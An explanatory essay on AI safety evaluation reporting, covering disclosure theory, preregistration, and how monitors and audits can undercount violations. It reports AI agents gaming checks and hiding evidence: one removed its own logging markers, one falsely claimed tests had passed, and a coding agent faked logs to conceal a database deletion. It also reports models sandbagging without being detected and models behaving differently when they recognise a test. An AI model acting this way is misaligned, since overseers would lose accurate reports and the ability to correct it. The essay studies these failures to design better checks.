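The widest audit of missing evaluations covers social impacts and does not include refusal tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 sources published after release, most of them by outsiders. The researchers rated each source from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. The gap comes partly from the method, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations of these topics.

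Changes in one company's reporting over time are more revealing. Meta reported its bias tests in detail for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. Across developers, reporting on environmental impact fell after the third quarter of 2023. Reporting on bias also declined, though its average rating recovered from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025. Developers reported most consistently on sensitive content, the topic closest to safety recall.

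Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said of environmental costs that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another called bias "something we downplay" in the current political climate. Others described a shortage of staff and usable tests. One said that evaluations are often run only if they support product adoption, affect business measures or are required by regulation. So a missing result can mean that the developer hid it, never ran the test, or had no good test to run.

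Developers sometimes describe a review without reporting what it found. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that Google's blog post announcing Gemini Flash 2.0 in December 2024 described a review by the company's Responsibility and Safety Committee but gave no findings or benchmarks. Developers can also leave an unfavourable event unexplained. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025).

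Some omissions are reasonable, such as the two nearly saturated prompt injection tests that OpenAI dropped from its GPT-6 Astra card. Such a test can still reveal a sharp decline, even though it can no longer show improvement. If recent models score 99.8% and the candidate scores 97%, the candidate fails 15 times as often. A developer that retires a test should therefore publish the candidate's score on it one last time.

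Hazardous details are another good reason to withhold evidence, but usually only part of it. A developer can keep the prompts of a biological weapons test secret and still publish the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) recommends showing the sensitive details to an independent body and including that body's statement in the report. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that redactions should not conceal findings merely because they are unfavourable. One way to judge a developer's reason for withholding a result is to ask whether it would also have applied to a good result. If a developer leaves out a self-harm result because the test has too few cases, it should also have left out that test's result when the score was high.

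### When readers should treat silence as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more than its customers about a product's quality. In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom each argued that sellers would end up revealing almost everything, a result called *unraveling*, which *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) summarises. Applied to a safety test, the argument needs these premises:

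- The developer has a result, and readers know that it does.
- The developer can prove the result. It can withhold it but cannot falsify it.
- Publishing costs the developer nothing.
- The developer wants readers to think its model as safe as possible, and readers know this.
- Readers notice a missing result and work out what it implies.

Suppose that a developer's recall on self-harm is equally likely to be 80%, 85%, 90%, 95% or 100%. If every developer stayed silent, readers would assume the average, 90%, so developers with 95% or 100% would do better by publishing. Readers would then expect the silent developers to average 85%, so those with 90% would publish too. The average for the rest would then be 82.5%, so those with 85% would also publish. Only developers with 80% have nothing to gain by publishing, so readers can take silence to mean 80%. The developer in the worked example, whose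 recall on self-harm is 85%, would publish it.

Dye replied in 1985 that the argument can fail when readers do not know whether the seller has any evidence. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) identifies a second condition for this failure, which is that the seller cannot prove that it has none. Suppose that only 50 of 100 developers have run the self-harm test, with ten at each of the five scores. The untested models are just as safe on average. Readers who see no score now face a mixed group:

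| Developers who publish nothing | Number | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Did not run the test | 50 | 90% |
| Scored 80% | 10 | 80% |
| Scored 85% | 10 | 85% |
| **All silent developers** | **70** | **87.9%** |

A developer with a result of 85% stays silent because that makes it look about three points better, while one with 90% publishes because silence would make it look worse. Readers' estimate for the silent group is right on average, but they cannot tell which 20 developers are hiding a bad result.

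If 95 of the 100 developers had run the test, with 19 at each score, the silent group would be the five untested developers and the 19 that scored 80%. Their average would be 82.1%, so a developer with 85% would publish. Silence is therefore stronger evidence against a developer when nearly every developer runs the test, or when that developer reported it last time, and weak evidence when the test is new or expensive.

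The remaining premises can fail too. Publishing a result harms the developer when it would help attackers or competitors. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) studies what senders disclose when readers don't know how much disclosure would harm the sender, and finds that this uncertainty can lead senders to disclose unfavourable news systematically. A developer that reports some regressions in its cards, as OpenAI does, might therefore still leave others out. Many customers may also never notice that a category has disappeared, in which case the developer loses nothing by dropping it.

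### Requiring a list of the tests

Dye's argument implies a remedy, which is to require the developer to list every safety test it ran, including those whose results it withholds. Readers could then tell a withheld result from a test the developer never ran. In the example, they would see that the developer had tested self-harm but published no score. They could assume a score of 80%, so the developer would do better to publish its 85%.

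The list works only if the developer cannot leave a test off it, so someone else has to be able to check it, for example by comparing it with the records of the computers that ran the tests. The list also has to include every checkpoint, configuration and judge that the developer tried, or readers will not be able to tell that a score is the best of eight attempts.

A list could discourage testing. In the model in *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), gathering evidence costs money, and making the process visible leads the sender (here, the developer) to gather less. A developer that expects a bad result on self-harm may prefer to skip that test rather than list it without a result, which would look suspicious. The model assumes the sender cannot hide evidence, and its conclusion might be different if the sender could, so it does not settle the question for AI. Still, it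 is a reason to combine the list with a minimum set of tests that every developer must run.

Timing also needs a rule. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* models a sender with dated evidence, who reveals bad news only once it is too old to affect what people think of the present. A developer could similarly wait to publish a model's worst result until it has replaced the model. The developer should therefore publish the list with the release and meet a deadline for any results still to come.

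Penalties for hiding results may work less well than they appear to. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) describes a 2017 model by Dye in which a seller that hides bad information must compensate buyers who overpaid. Higher damages can lead to less disclosure, because buyers who expect compensation worry less about the seller's silence. In more recent models, a seller may still reveal very bad news to protect its reputation. The effect also depends on whether compensation goes to the people harmed, which is uncertain when a chatbot's answer hurts someone who never bought anything.

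### What reporting standards such as STREAM cover

STREAM, the standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed, sets out what a developer should report about tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They wrote it with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. Its checklist asks for, among other things:

- the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test;
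- the number of test items and the method of scoring, including whether anyone compared an automated judge with people or other judges;
- the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result;
- results under alternative conditions;
- the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether it registered them in advance.

These items would have exposed the problem with o1's card and would make a change of judge easier to notice. They give less protection against a dropped category or a hidden test, because the checklist does not require a list of all the tests the developer ran. A developer could answer every question about four categories and never mention the fifth. McCaslin and colleagues also make clear that STREAM assesses only the quality of reporting, so a well-described test can still be a poor one. To use STREAM for non-regression tests, a developer would have to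 add the predecessor's results, the newly unsafe cases and the margin.

Reed and colleagues applied the standard to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports, and seven were met by none. No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers had prompted the model, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusions. For the same virology test, Google gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

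All three reports came out before STREAM existed, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. So their findings are better evidence of what developers tend to omit than of how today's reports would score.

Checklists can also reward the appearance of openness. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, searched the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face for terms related to safety. They found such content for 75.2% of the models, but it was often a general warning that the model might produce harmful text, without reference to any test or observed failure. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a way to summarise published test results, warns that its own completeness scores carry the same risk, because developers could present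 complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing.

### Registering tests in advance

A developer that registers a test files a dated plan before it sees the results, so readers can later compare the plan with the report. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes registering the harm categories, the failure rates the test should be able to detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before the developer decides on deployment. If the developer in the worked example had registered five categories, readers could tell that a report on four left one out.

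Developers cannot specify everything at the start, because they do not yet know which checkpoint they will choose. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* solves a similar problem by splitting registration into two stages. Adapted to a safety comparison, the stages could look like this:

| Stage | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Before training the candidate | Categories, number of cases, predecessor, judge, measures and margins |
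| After choosing a checkpoint, before running the final test | Exact version and settings, number of checkpoints tried, any changes to the first plan |

The second stage deals with the best-of-eight problem, because the developer must commit to one checkpoint before it sees the final scores. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) likewise recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested.

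A registered plan also prevents the developer from choosing a convenient method of analysis afterwards. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how harnesses affect measured safety, found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it. Its analysis was registered in advance, including a limit of two percentage points either way for treating two results as equivalent. The paper describes such registration as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

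Protocols now exist, including Carro, Burnell and colleagues' *PREP-Eval v1.0*, but few people seem to use them. *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a funding appeal to build a registration tool, reports that *Evaluation Cards* found its registration field filled in for none of 635 benchmarks. The appeal's author has an interest in showing that the tool is needed, and an empty field could also mean that a plan existed but nobody recorded it.

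Registration must allow the developer to correct mistakes. If the developer discovers that 20 test cases have the wrong labels, it should correct them, state when and why, and publish the result with and without the correction. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh all the evidence together instead of following a fixed rule. They suggest that these companies still publish examples of results that would indicate higher risk, without committing to act on them. For a release gate, this is weaker than a margin fixed in advance, because the company can still change its mind after seeing the scores.

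A developer that wants to keep its plan secret can publish a hash of it and then publish the text later. Anyone can then check that the text has not changed. But the developer could register hashes of eight different plans and later reveal only the one that its results satisfy. The register therefore has to show how many plans each developer filed for a release, and its rules have to require the developer to reveal all of them eventually.

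## When the system under test leaves less evidence

A developer that publishes every result can still overstate a candidate's safety, because it can count only the violations that somebody has found. The problem is small when a tester sends 200 harmful requests and knows the total. It is larger when an agent works on open-ended tasks and nobody knows how many rules it broke. A *monitor*, which is a program or model that watches the agent, flags some of the violations. An audit of the logs later finds some of those that the monitor missed. The tester then calculates:

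measured recall = violations flagged ÷ (violations flagged + violations found only by the audit)

True safety recall also includes the violations that nobody found. In this invented example, each version commits 100 violations.

| | Predecessor | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the monitor | 80 | 70 |
| Found only by the audit | 20 | 10 |
| Never found | 0 | 20 |
| **True recall** | **80%** | **70%** |
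| **Measured recall** | **80 ÷ 100 = 80%** | **70 ÷ 80 = 87.5%** |

True recall falls by 10 points, but measured recall rises by 7.5 points, so the candidate passes a non-regression rule. The number of known violations also falls, from 100 to 80, which looks like a second improvement.

The error comes from a difference in *audit sensitivity*, the share of missed violations that a later audit finds. It is 100% for the predecessor and 33% for the candidate. The candidate would have scored above 80% if the audit had found 17 or fewer of its 30 missed violations. If the audit had found half of the missed violations for both versions, the scores would have been 88.9% for the predecessor and 82.4% for the candidate. Both scores would have been too high, and the measured loss would have been 6.5 points instead of ten, but the predecessor would correctly have scored higher.

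A larger test does not help. The false gain of 7.5 points could be due to chance with 100 violations per version, but it would be statistically significant with 1,000 independent violations per version and the same proportions.

### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers meet this problem when they evaluate screening tests. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA level is above a threshold, so they learn little about cancers in men below it. Begg and Greenes analysed the resulting error, known as verification bias, in 1983.

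A test's sensitivity, or recall, is the share of sick people it detects. If researchers evaluating a blood test for cancer leave out everyone who did not have a biopsy, they leave out most of the cancers the test missed and overestimate its sensitivity. According to *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, they also underestimate its specificity, the share of healthy people the test correctly clears.

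Checking negative results by a different method from positive ones can also cause bias. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives the example of a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients whose scans looked normal or nearly normal, only 57 had an angiogram, the reference test. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of later signs of embolism. An AI developer does something similar if people investigate every run the monitor flags but a second model only skims the rest.

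Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction, but the study that describes the PSA example finds such corrections inadequate when the test misses few cases, and a good safety monitor should miss few. When comparing AI versions, an auditor can also give both versions' unflagged runs the same attention and still recognise fewer of the candidate's violations, because the candidate's logs contain less evidence. The problem then lies in the auditor's review, which serves as the reference test, as well as in the choice of runs to check.

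### An agent that removed its own markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites and tests its own code, removed logging that its test depended on for evidence. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the agent to try to fix a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that powered it. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without using the tool. In one log, it reported that six software tests had passed, although it had run none.

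To detect this, the researchers had the agent's software add markers to the record whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each version of the agent attempted three programming tasks, each worth up to two points. The first point required a log with no invented tool calls. A version that earned it could earn the second by really using tools in every call to the model.

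Over 150 rounds, two versions stood out:

| Version | Average score | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Node 96 | 1.67 of 2 | Removed invented tool results from the model's text |
| Node 114 | 2.0 of 2 | Stopped adding the markers |

Node 114 reached its perfect score after only two modifications. It had removed the markers despite instructions not to change them, so the check found no invented tool calls even though the fault remained. An acceptance gate that compared scores would have chosen node 114 over node 96, which had reduced the fault. The researchers could see what had happened because the archive recorded every code change.

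Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent while it edited itself, but the code that added the markers was still in a file the agent could edit. They report that agents gamed the score more often when the functions were visible, but give no rates. Hiding the functions therefore seems to have reduced the gaming without preventing it.

This is a single case from one run, and the two scores differ by one point across three tasks. The fault was a reliability problem, though a false report of passed tests could easily become a safety problem. The case does not show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The system favoured high-scoring versions when choosing which to develop further, and an edit can raise the score by removing either the fault or the evidence of it.

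Retesting the winner on new tasks would not have exposed node 114. A retest corrects for luck, such as the optimizer's curse, but the check would have found no markers on the new tasks either.

### Blind spots that nobody intended

People can weaken a monitor for good reasons. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, studied rules that security teams use to detect attacks on computer networks. Each rule raises an alert when it finds a suspicious pattern in the logs. One security centre they cite received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, about 0.01% of which were real attacks. To reduce false alarms, maintainers add *exclusions*, which stop a rule from raising alerts about activity the maintainers consider harmless.

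For example, one rule raised an alert when someone deleted important scheduled tasks on a Windows computer. Upgrades to Microsoft's Defender antivirus program kept setting it off, so a maintainer excluded the type of account that the upgrades used. The exclusion solved a real problem, but no one noted in the rule or its history when to reconsider it.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran studied nine years of changes in SigmaHQ, a public collection of such rules. Across 8,234 revisions, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The average number of exclusions per rule rose from less than 0.1 in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026. In 31% of cases, the maintainer only added an item to an existing list, so comparing the structure of the old and new rules would have shown no change.

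An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, and three quarters of the removals happened within the first year. The researchers suggest that exclusions persist because people usually review a rule in response to an alert, and an exclusion stops the alert.

The same thing could happen to an AI developer whose audits start from its monitor's alerts. Suppose the predecessor in the first example keeps the same model, but the developer adds an exclusion to the monitor to reduce false alarms. The exclusion hides 20 violations, ten that the monitor would have flagged and ten that the audit would have found. Measured recall rises from 80% to 87.5% while true recall falls to 70%, even though nobody tried to mislead anyone.

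Some exclusions in SigmaHQ applied to the only rule in the collection that covered a particular type of attack. These exclusions could do the most damage, but they lasted about as long as the rest. There were only 71 of them, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

The study measures changes to the rules, not missed attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran estimate that an attacker without special privileges could make their activity match 64.1% of the exclusions based on file paths, which suggests that many of these exclusions reduce protection as well as noise. They used a program to identify exclusions, and one of them checked its results by hand on 120 revisions. About 83% of the exclusions the program reported were real, and it found an estimated 91% of all real exclusions. A public rule collection also differs from an AI agent's monitor, so the study shows how blind spots can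 build up through reasonable decisions, but not how many AI monitors have them.

### Behaving better in a test

A model that recognizes it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*) can also behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Violations that would occur in ordinary use then never happen during the test, so even a perfect audit of the test logs would find nothing.

Test recognition can make the less safe of two versions look safer. Suppose the predecessor breaks the rules in 10% of ordinary tasks and the candidate in 15%. The predecessor recognises 10% of tests and the candidate recognises 50%, and both always follow the rules when they recognise a test. The measured rate of rule-breaking is then 9% for the predecessor and 7.5% for the candidate.

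OpenAI published measurements of evaluation awareness in its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra. Some came from its own tests and others from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Both organisations counted how often the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
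| Apollo's tests of deception and sabotage | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |

Apollo used GPT-5.5 because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. In Apollo's tests, Astra's rate of writing that it might be in a test was 50.6% at the highest reasoning setting. These figures would be too low if models recognised tests without writing that they had. A model could also mention a possible test without changing its behaviour. Models suspected a test in 0.76% of the real coding sessions that OpenAI used as the basis for its simulation.

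In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra's awareness of being tested was high and Apollo had only three days for testing.

OpenAI's coding simulation gives better evidence about the effect of test awareness. The company took 54,218 tasks from its employees' work with Codex, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had both models generate the next turn. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. At level 3 or above, which covers actions such as deleting stored data without permission, Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34, a fall of 53%. When OpenAI left out tasks on which either model had mentioned a test, the fall was about 57%.

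Awareness that the models wrote down therefore does not explain the improvement, but unwritten awareness still could. OpenAI also asked another model to tell each simulated run from the real one. It mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the simulation was quite realistic but not perfect.

Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of supply-chain attacks, Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly concluded that the target is fake, the test overstates the risk. The institute does not yet know how much this suspicion affected Astra's behaviour. It also notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described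 parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope.

OpenAI also tries to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. A second model reads the reasoning in runs that passed a test and judges whether thoughts about grading or monitoring seem to have led to the good result. It judged this to be so more often for Astra than for Sol on some tests, and less often on others. OpenAI warns that these judgements cannot establish cause, since they rely on interpreting what the tested model wrote.

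### When a model's reasoning reveals less

Most of these measurements depend on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less *monitorable* than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that Astra's misbehaviour is harder for a monitor to detect. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information.

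The Astra card compares monitors with access to different parts of the record. The results below come from ordinary tests, in which OpenAI did nothing to encourage concealment.

| What the monitor sees | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning |
| Actions and outputs only | Easier to monitor |
| Reasoning, actions and outputs | Harder to monitor at most lengths of output |

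Most of the loss in the first row occurs because Astra writes shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closes when Astra reasons at greater length, though its reasoning remained less informative in two of the test environments. A model can write less informative reasoning without trying to hide anything. The better result for actions and outputs is only partly reassuring, because in one test it arose because Astra concealed forbidden information less skilfully than Sol, not because it was less inclined to conceal it.

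OpenAI also instructed both models to *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly, on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both did so, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, Astra left far less evidence than Sol. A monitor that read the models' reasoning caught less than 11% of Astra's sandbagging, compared with nearly 100% of Sol's. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also saw the answers, caught almost none of it for either model. Both models were following instructions, so the experiment does not show that Astra sandbags on its own.

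In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy service but did not tell it to hide. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When a message mentioned this monitor, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor's recall fell substantially. A monitor that also saw the actions still caught every attack. Losing the reasoning therefore matters most for violations that look innocent from the actions alone, such as a wrong answer that could be an honest mistake.

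OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so tasks that require written reasoning should still leave evidence. But Astra can do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that, under this condition, Astra can solve about half of competition mathematics problems at a difficulty of 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It warns that Astra's figure may be too high if the problems were in its training data. The institute tested abilities that could help a model evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra actually evades it.

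Outside testers may have even less evidence. They usually see summaries of the reasoning instead of the full text, and in the institute's long cybersecurity simulations, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. An outside audit of Astra could therefore be less sensitive than OpenAI's own, even if both examined the same runs.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol overall. The sandbagging results do come from such tests, but Astra's reasoning was also less informative in the ordinary tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, praises OpenAI's statements about monitoring but argues that they seem to play down how much harder it has become.

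The loss also affects how to read the 53% fall in serious flags in the coding simulation, because OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour there by judging the chain of thought. If both models had committed the same number of serious violations, a monitor that caught 90% of Sol's would have to catch only 42% of Astra's to produce 73 flags for Sol and 34 for Astra. Such a large loss is unlikely for serious violations, since OpenAI found that highly destructive actions are usually recognisable without the reasoning. Astra also did better in tests that count visible actions. For example, Sol tried to get round a blocked command in 5% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

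The improvement in minor violations is less certain. The share of tasks with a flag at level 1 or 2 fell from 19.46% for Sol to 13.62% for Astra, but these flags include overstated confidence and exaggerated claims of success, which can be hard to recognise from actions alone. If the monitor caught 90% of Sol's minor violations but only 63% of Astra's, the two models' true rates would be about the same. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to measure how many violations the monitor missed for each model.

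## Checks that still work when evidence may be missing

When a candidate may leave less evidence than its predecessor, a tester has to check the records before trusting recall figures calculated from them. The first checks need only the developer's existing logs, while later ones need planted violations, separate recording systems and, finally, outside evaluators.

### Compare the records before comparing recall

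The tester first compares the records from each version on the same cases: the share of runs with a complete log, the share of actions that were visible to the monitor, and the kinds of record in each log. If any of these falls by more than a margin fixed in advance, the candidate fails, whatever its recall. Suppose the predecessor produced complete logs in 995 of 1,000 runs and the candidate in 950. With a one-point margin, the candidate would fail, and the developer would have to repair the logging before comparing recall. This check would have stopped node 114, the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed its own markers.

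A safety check can stop working without visibly changing a system's results. In *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, Alzahrani (2026) audited an agent that invests in a simulated market and contains no language model. One part of the agent rejects market scenarios that look unreliable. When Alzahrani bypassed this part, the agent's results did not visibly change, so a comparison of average scores would have missed that the check was gone.

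Coverage can also fall because of a change outside the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes a flaw that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. Changing one environment variable, a setting that programs read when they run, made the system misclassify the agents' traffic, so that traffic was much less likely to reach the monitor. Testing the monitor on the traffic it received would not have revealed this. In October 2026, METR argued that developers should protect such tools as critical security infrastructure, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

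Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a similar rule for single tasks in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. Under their rule, a harness would accept a task as complete only if the record contains specified items that someone can check, such as a test run or a list of changed files. They found such a requirement in the documentation of only two of 12 public agent systems, though others may have an undocumented one.

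Comparing logs takes little effort, but it shows only whether records exist. GPT-6 Astra's short reasoning would pass a completeness test because the log contains everything the model wrote. An agent's full but false account of its actions would also pass.

### Count missing runs as unknown

Suppose the predecessor handled 190 of 200 harmful cases safely, with complete logs for all of them. The candidate handled 184 safely and six unsafely, and left incomplete logs for the other ten. Its safety recall depends on how the tester treats those ten.

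| Treatment of the ten runs | Candidate's safety recall |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 184 ÷ 190 = 96.8% |
| Count them all as safe | 194 ÷ 200 = 97% |
| Count them all as unsafe | 184 ÷ 200 = 92% |

Leaving out the ten unlogged runs makes the candidate look better than its predecessor, but this assumes that they went as well as the logged ones. That is doubtful if the same fault broke the log and caused harm. Depending on how those ten runs went, the candidate's result could be anywhere from 92% to 97%, and it beat the predecessor's 95% only if at least seven of them were safe. Because the low end is three points below the predecessor, the data cannot show that the candidate is no more than two points worse, even before the tester allows for chance.

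If the predecessor's logs also have gaps, the range for the difference in recall widens. With 188 safe runs, eight unsafe and four incomplete, the predecessor's recall lies between 94% and 96%. The change could then range from a loss of four percentage points (92 − 96) to a gain of three (97 − 94). The tester can narrow the range by recovering logs or rerunning the affected cases. If logs are missing for the same cases again, somebody should find out why.

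Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, gives a more general rule for judging incomplete records. For each rule that a group of agents must follow, a "diagnostic contract" defines a violation and lists the records that could establish one. The tester then considers every way the run could have gone that fits the records, and reaches one of three verdicts:

- *supported*, if the agents broke the rule in all of them;
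- *ruled out*, if they broke it in none;
- *unknown*, if the records fit both possibilities.

In the example above, the six unsafe runs are supported violations, the 184 safe runs are ruled out as violations, and the ten runs with incomplete logs are unknown. If the surviving records contradict one another, the measurement is invalid under Han's method and there is no verdict.

Han proves that deleting records can change a supported or ruled-out verdict to unknown but can never reverse it. Deleting a record can only add to the ways the run could have gone. If every possibility that fits the remaining records breaks the rule, so does every possibility that fits the full records. A gate that counts unknown runs as unsafe therefore gives a candidate no advantage from deleting logs. The proof does not cover an agent that edits a log or writes a false one, unless the change contradicts another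 record.

A correct answer does not show that the agents followed the rules. In one test, an evidence-admission step counted two copies of the same news story as independent reports, but the system still gave the right answer because a later agent corrected the mistake. The final answer was right in 43 of 72 runs where Han deliberately broke the rules for admitting evidence. An auditor who read only the logs of runs that ended in a wrong answer would have missed all 43.

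Han also used a language model to identify the broken rules. It found 26% of them from public outputs and 63% from internal records. With a generic prompt, its verdicts were often more certain than the records justified, but a prompt that stated the contracts largely prevented this. That prompt was less reliable on a system built by others. Removing irrelevant records should leave the verdict unchanged, and it did in all 287 valid pairs from Han's own benchmark, but in only 13 of 28 from the other system. A developer therefore has to test an AI auditor on the system it will audit.

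Alzahrani applies the same caution to claims about a single component. If replacing one part with a perfect version makes no difference, another part may be hiding the effect. The verdict is then "unresolved", which means that more evidence is needed and the component has not been cleared. The gate from So and colleagues handled this problem for overlapping safeguards by removing each one in turn.

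Counting unknown runs as unsafe will block some good candidates because of faulty logging. This gives developers a reason to fix the logging, but it won't catch a violation that leaves a complete log with no sign of anything wrong.

### Plant violations and see how many the audit finds

To estimate how much an audit misses, the tester can add violations whose location only the tester knows. In the earlier example with an uncorrected recall of 87.5%, the monitor flagged 70 of the candidate's violations and the audit found ten more. Suppose the tester also planted 30 violations that the monitor missed, and the audit found ten of them. The tester then calculates:

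audit sensitivity = planted violations found ÷ planted violations = 10 ÷ 30

missed by monitor = real violations found by audit ÷ audit sensitivity = 10 ÷ ⅓ = 30

corrected recall = flagged ÷ (flagged + missed by monitor) = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

The planted cases do not count among the 70 or the ten real discoveries.

Thirty planted cases give only a rough estimate. The 95% interval for the audit's sensitivity runs from about 19% to 51%, which puts the candidate's recall between roughly 57% and 78%. If the audit found all 30 violations planted in the predecessor's logs, the same method would put the predecessor's recall between 78% and 80%. The candidate is therefore probably worse, although it looked better before the correction. With 120 planted cases, of which the audit found 40, the candidate's range would narrow to about 64% to 75%. The full uncertainty is larger, because these ranges include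 only the uncertainty in the planted-case rate and the number of real discoveries, ten, is also small.

The method assumes that planted and real violations are equally hard to find. If the planted ones are more obvious, the audit might find half of them but only a third of the real ones. The tester would then estimate 20 missed violations instead of 30, and a recall of 78% instead of 70%. If the audit finds none of the planted cases, the formula divides by zero and the tester cannot estimate recall from that audit.

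Whether this assumption holds depends partly on how the tester plants a violation. Editing one into an existing log takes little work, but the log then contains whatever evidence the tester added, and a candidate that writes little reasoning might have left less. The tester can instead instruct each version to break a rule without attracting attention, as OpenAI did when it told Astra to sandbag. The evidence is then closer to what the candidate would leave unprompted, though an instructed violation may still look different from a spontaneous one. Auditors should not know how many cases the tester planted, or they may keep searching until they reach that number.

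In *How a Biased Judge Silently Disables Skill Retirement in Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) used planted defects to test graders. Their agent writes sections of research reports. It turns its failures into written advice, called skills, and drops skills that do not help, so it depends on a grader that detects failures. The researchers planted seven kinds of defect, one at a time, in 155 sections.

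| Planted defect | Caught by fixed checks | Flagged by a separate AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of formatting or citation fault | 100% | Often, but with little effect on its score for some |
| Reversed claim, such as "growth" changed to "decline" | 0% | 92.7% |
| Changed number | 5% | 98.5% |

Neither grader was enough alone. A developer that tested the fixed checks only with missing citations would have believed they caught everything. The planted cases therefore have to cover each kind of violation that matters, including violations that look normal.

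The study also shows why missed failures do more damage than random errors. In the main experiment, the agent drops a skill when the tasks that use it appear to pass at most 45% of the time. If the grader wrongly passes half of all failures, even a skill that always fails appears to pass half the time, so the agent keeps it however many trials it runs. Random errors in both directions mainly increase the number of trials the agent needs. In some settings, the agent stopped dropping bad skills but its reports did not get worse, so average quality did not reveal the fault.

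Zhang, Cui and colleagues created the lenient grader artificially, by changing some correct verdicts. The real judge they audited was too strict. It passed only about 1% of bad sections but failed about 95% of good ones, and it barely distinguished the two. A tester should therefore include known safe cases as well as known violations. The experiments were about report quality, so they don't measure error rates for safety judges.

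### Collect evidence the candidate cannot edit

An agent can hide evidence more easily if it keeps the only record of its actions. Ng and colleagues cite a coding agent that deleted a company's database, then created 4,000 fake users and false logs to hide the deletion. A log kept by the database server, outside the agent's reach, should have shown the deletion. A developer can also record network traffic outside the agent's sandbox and compare copies of its files from before and after a run. If the agent's log lists 40 tool calls and the tools recorded 43, the tester knows that three are missing from the agent's log.

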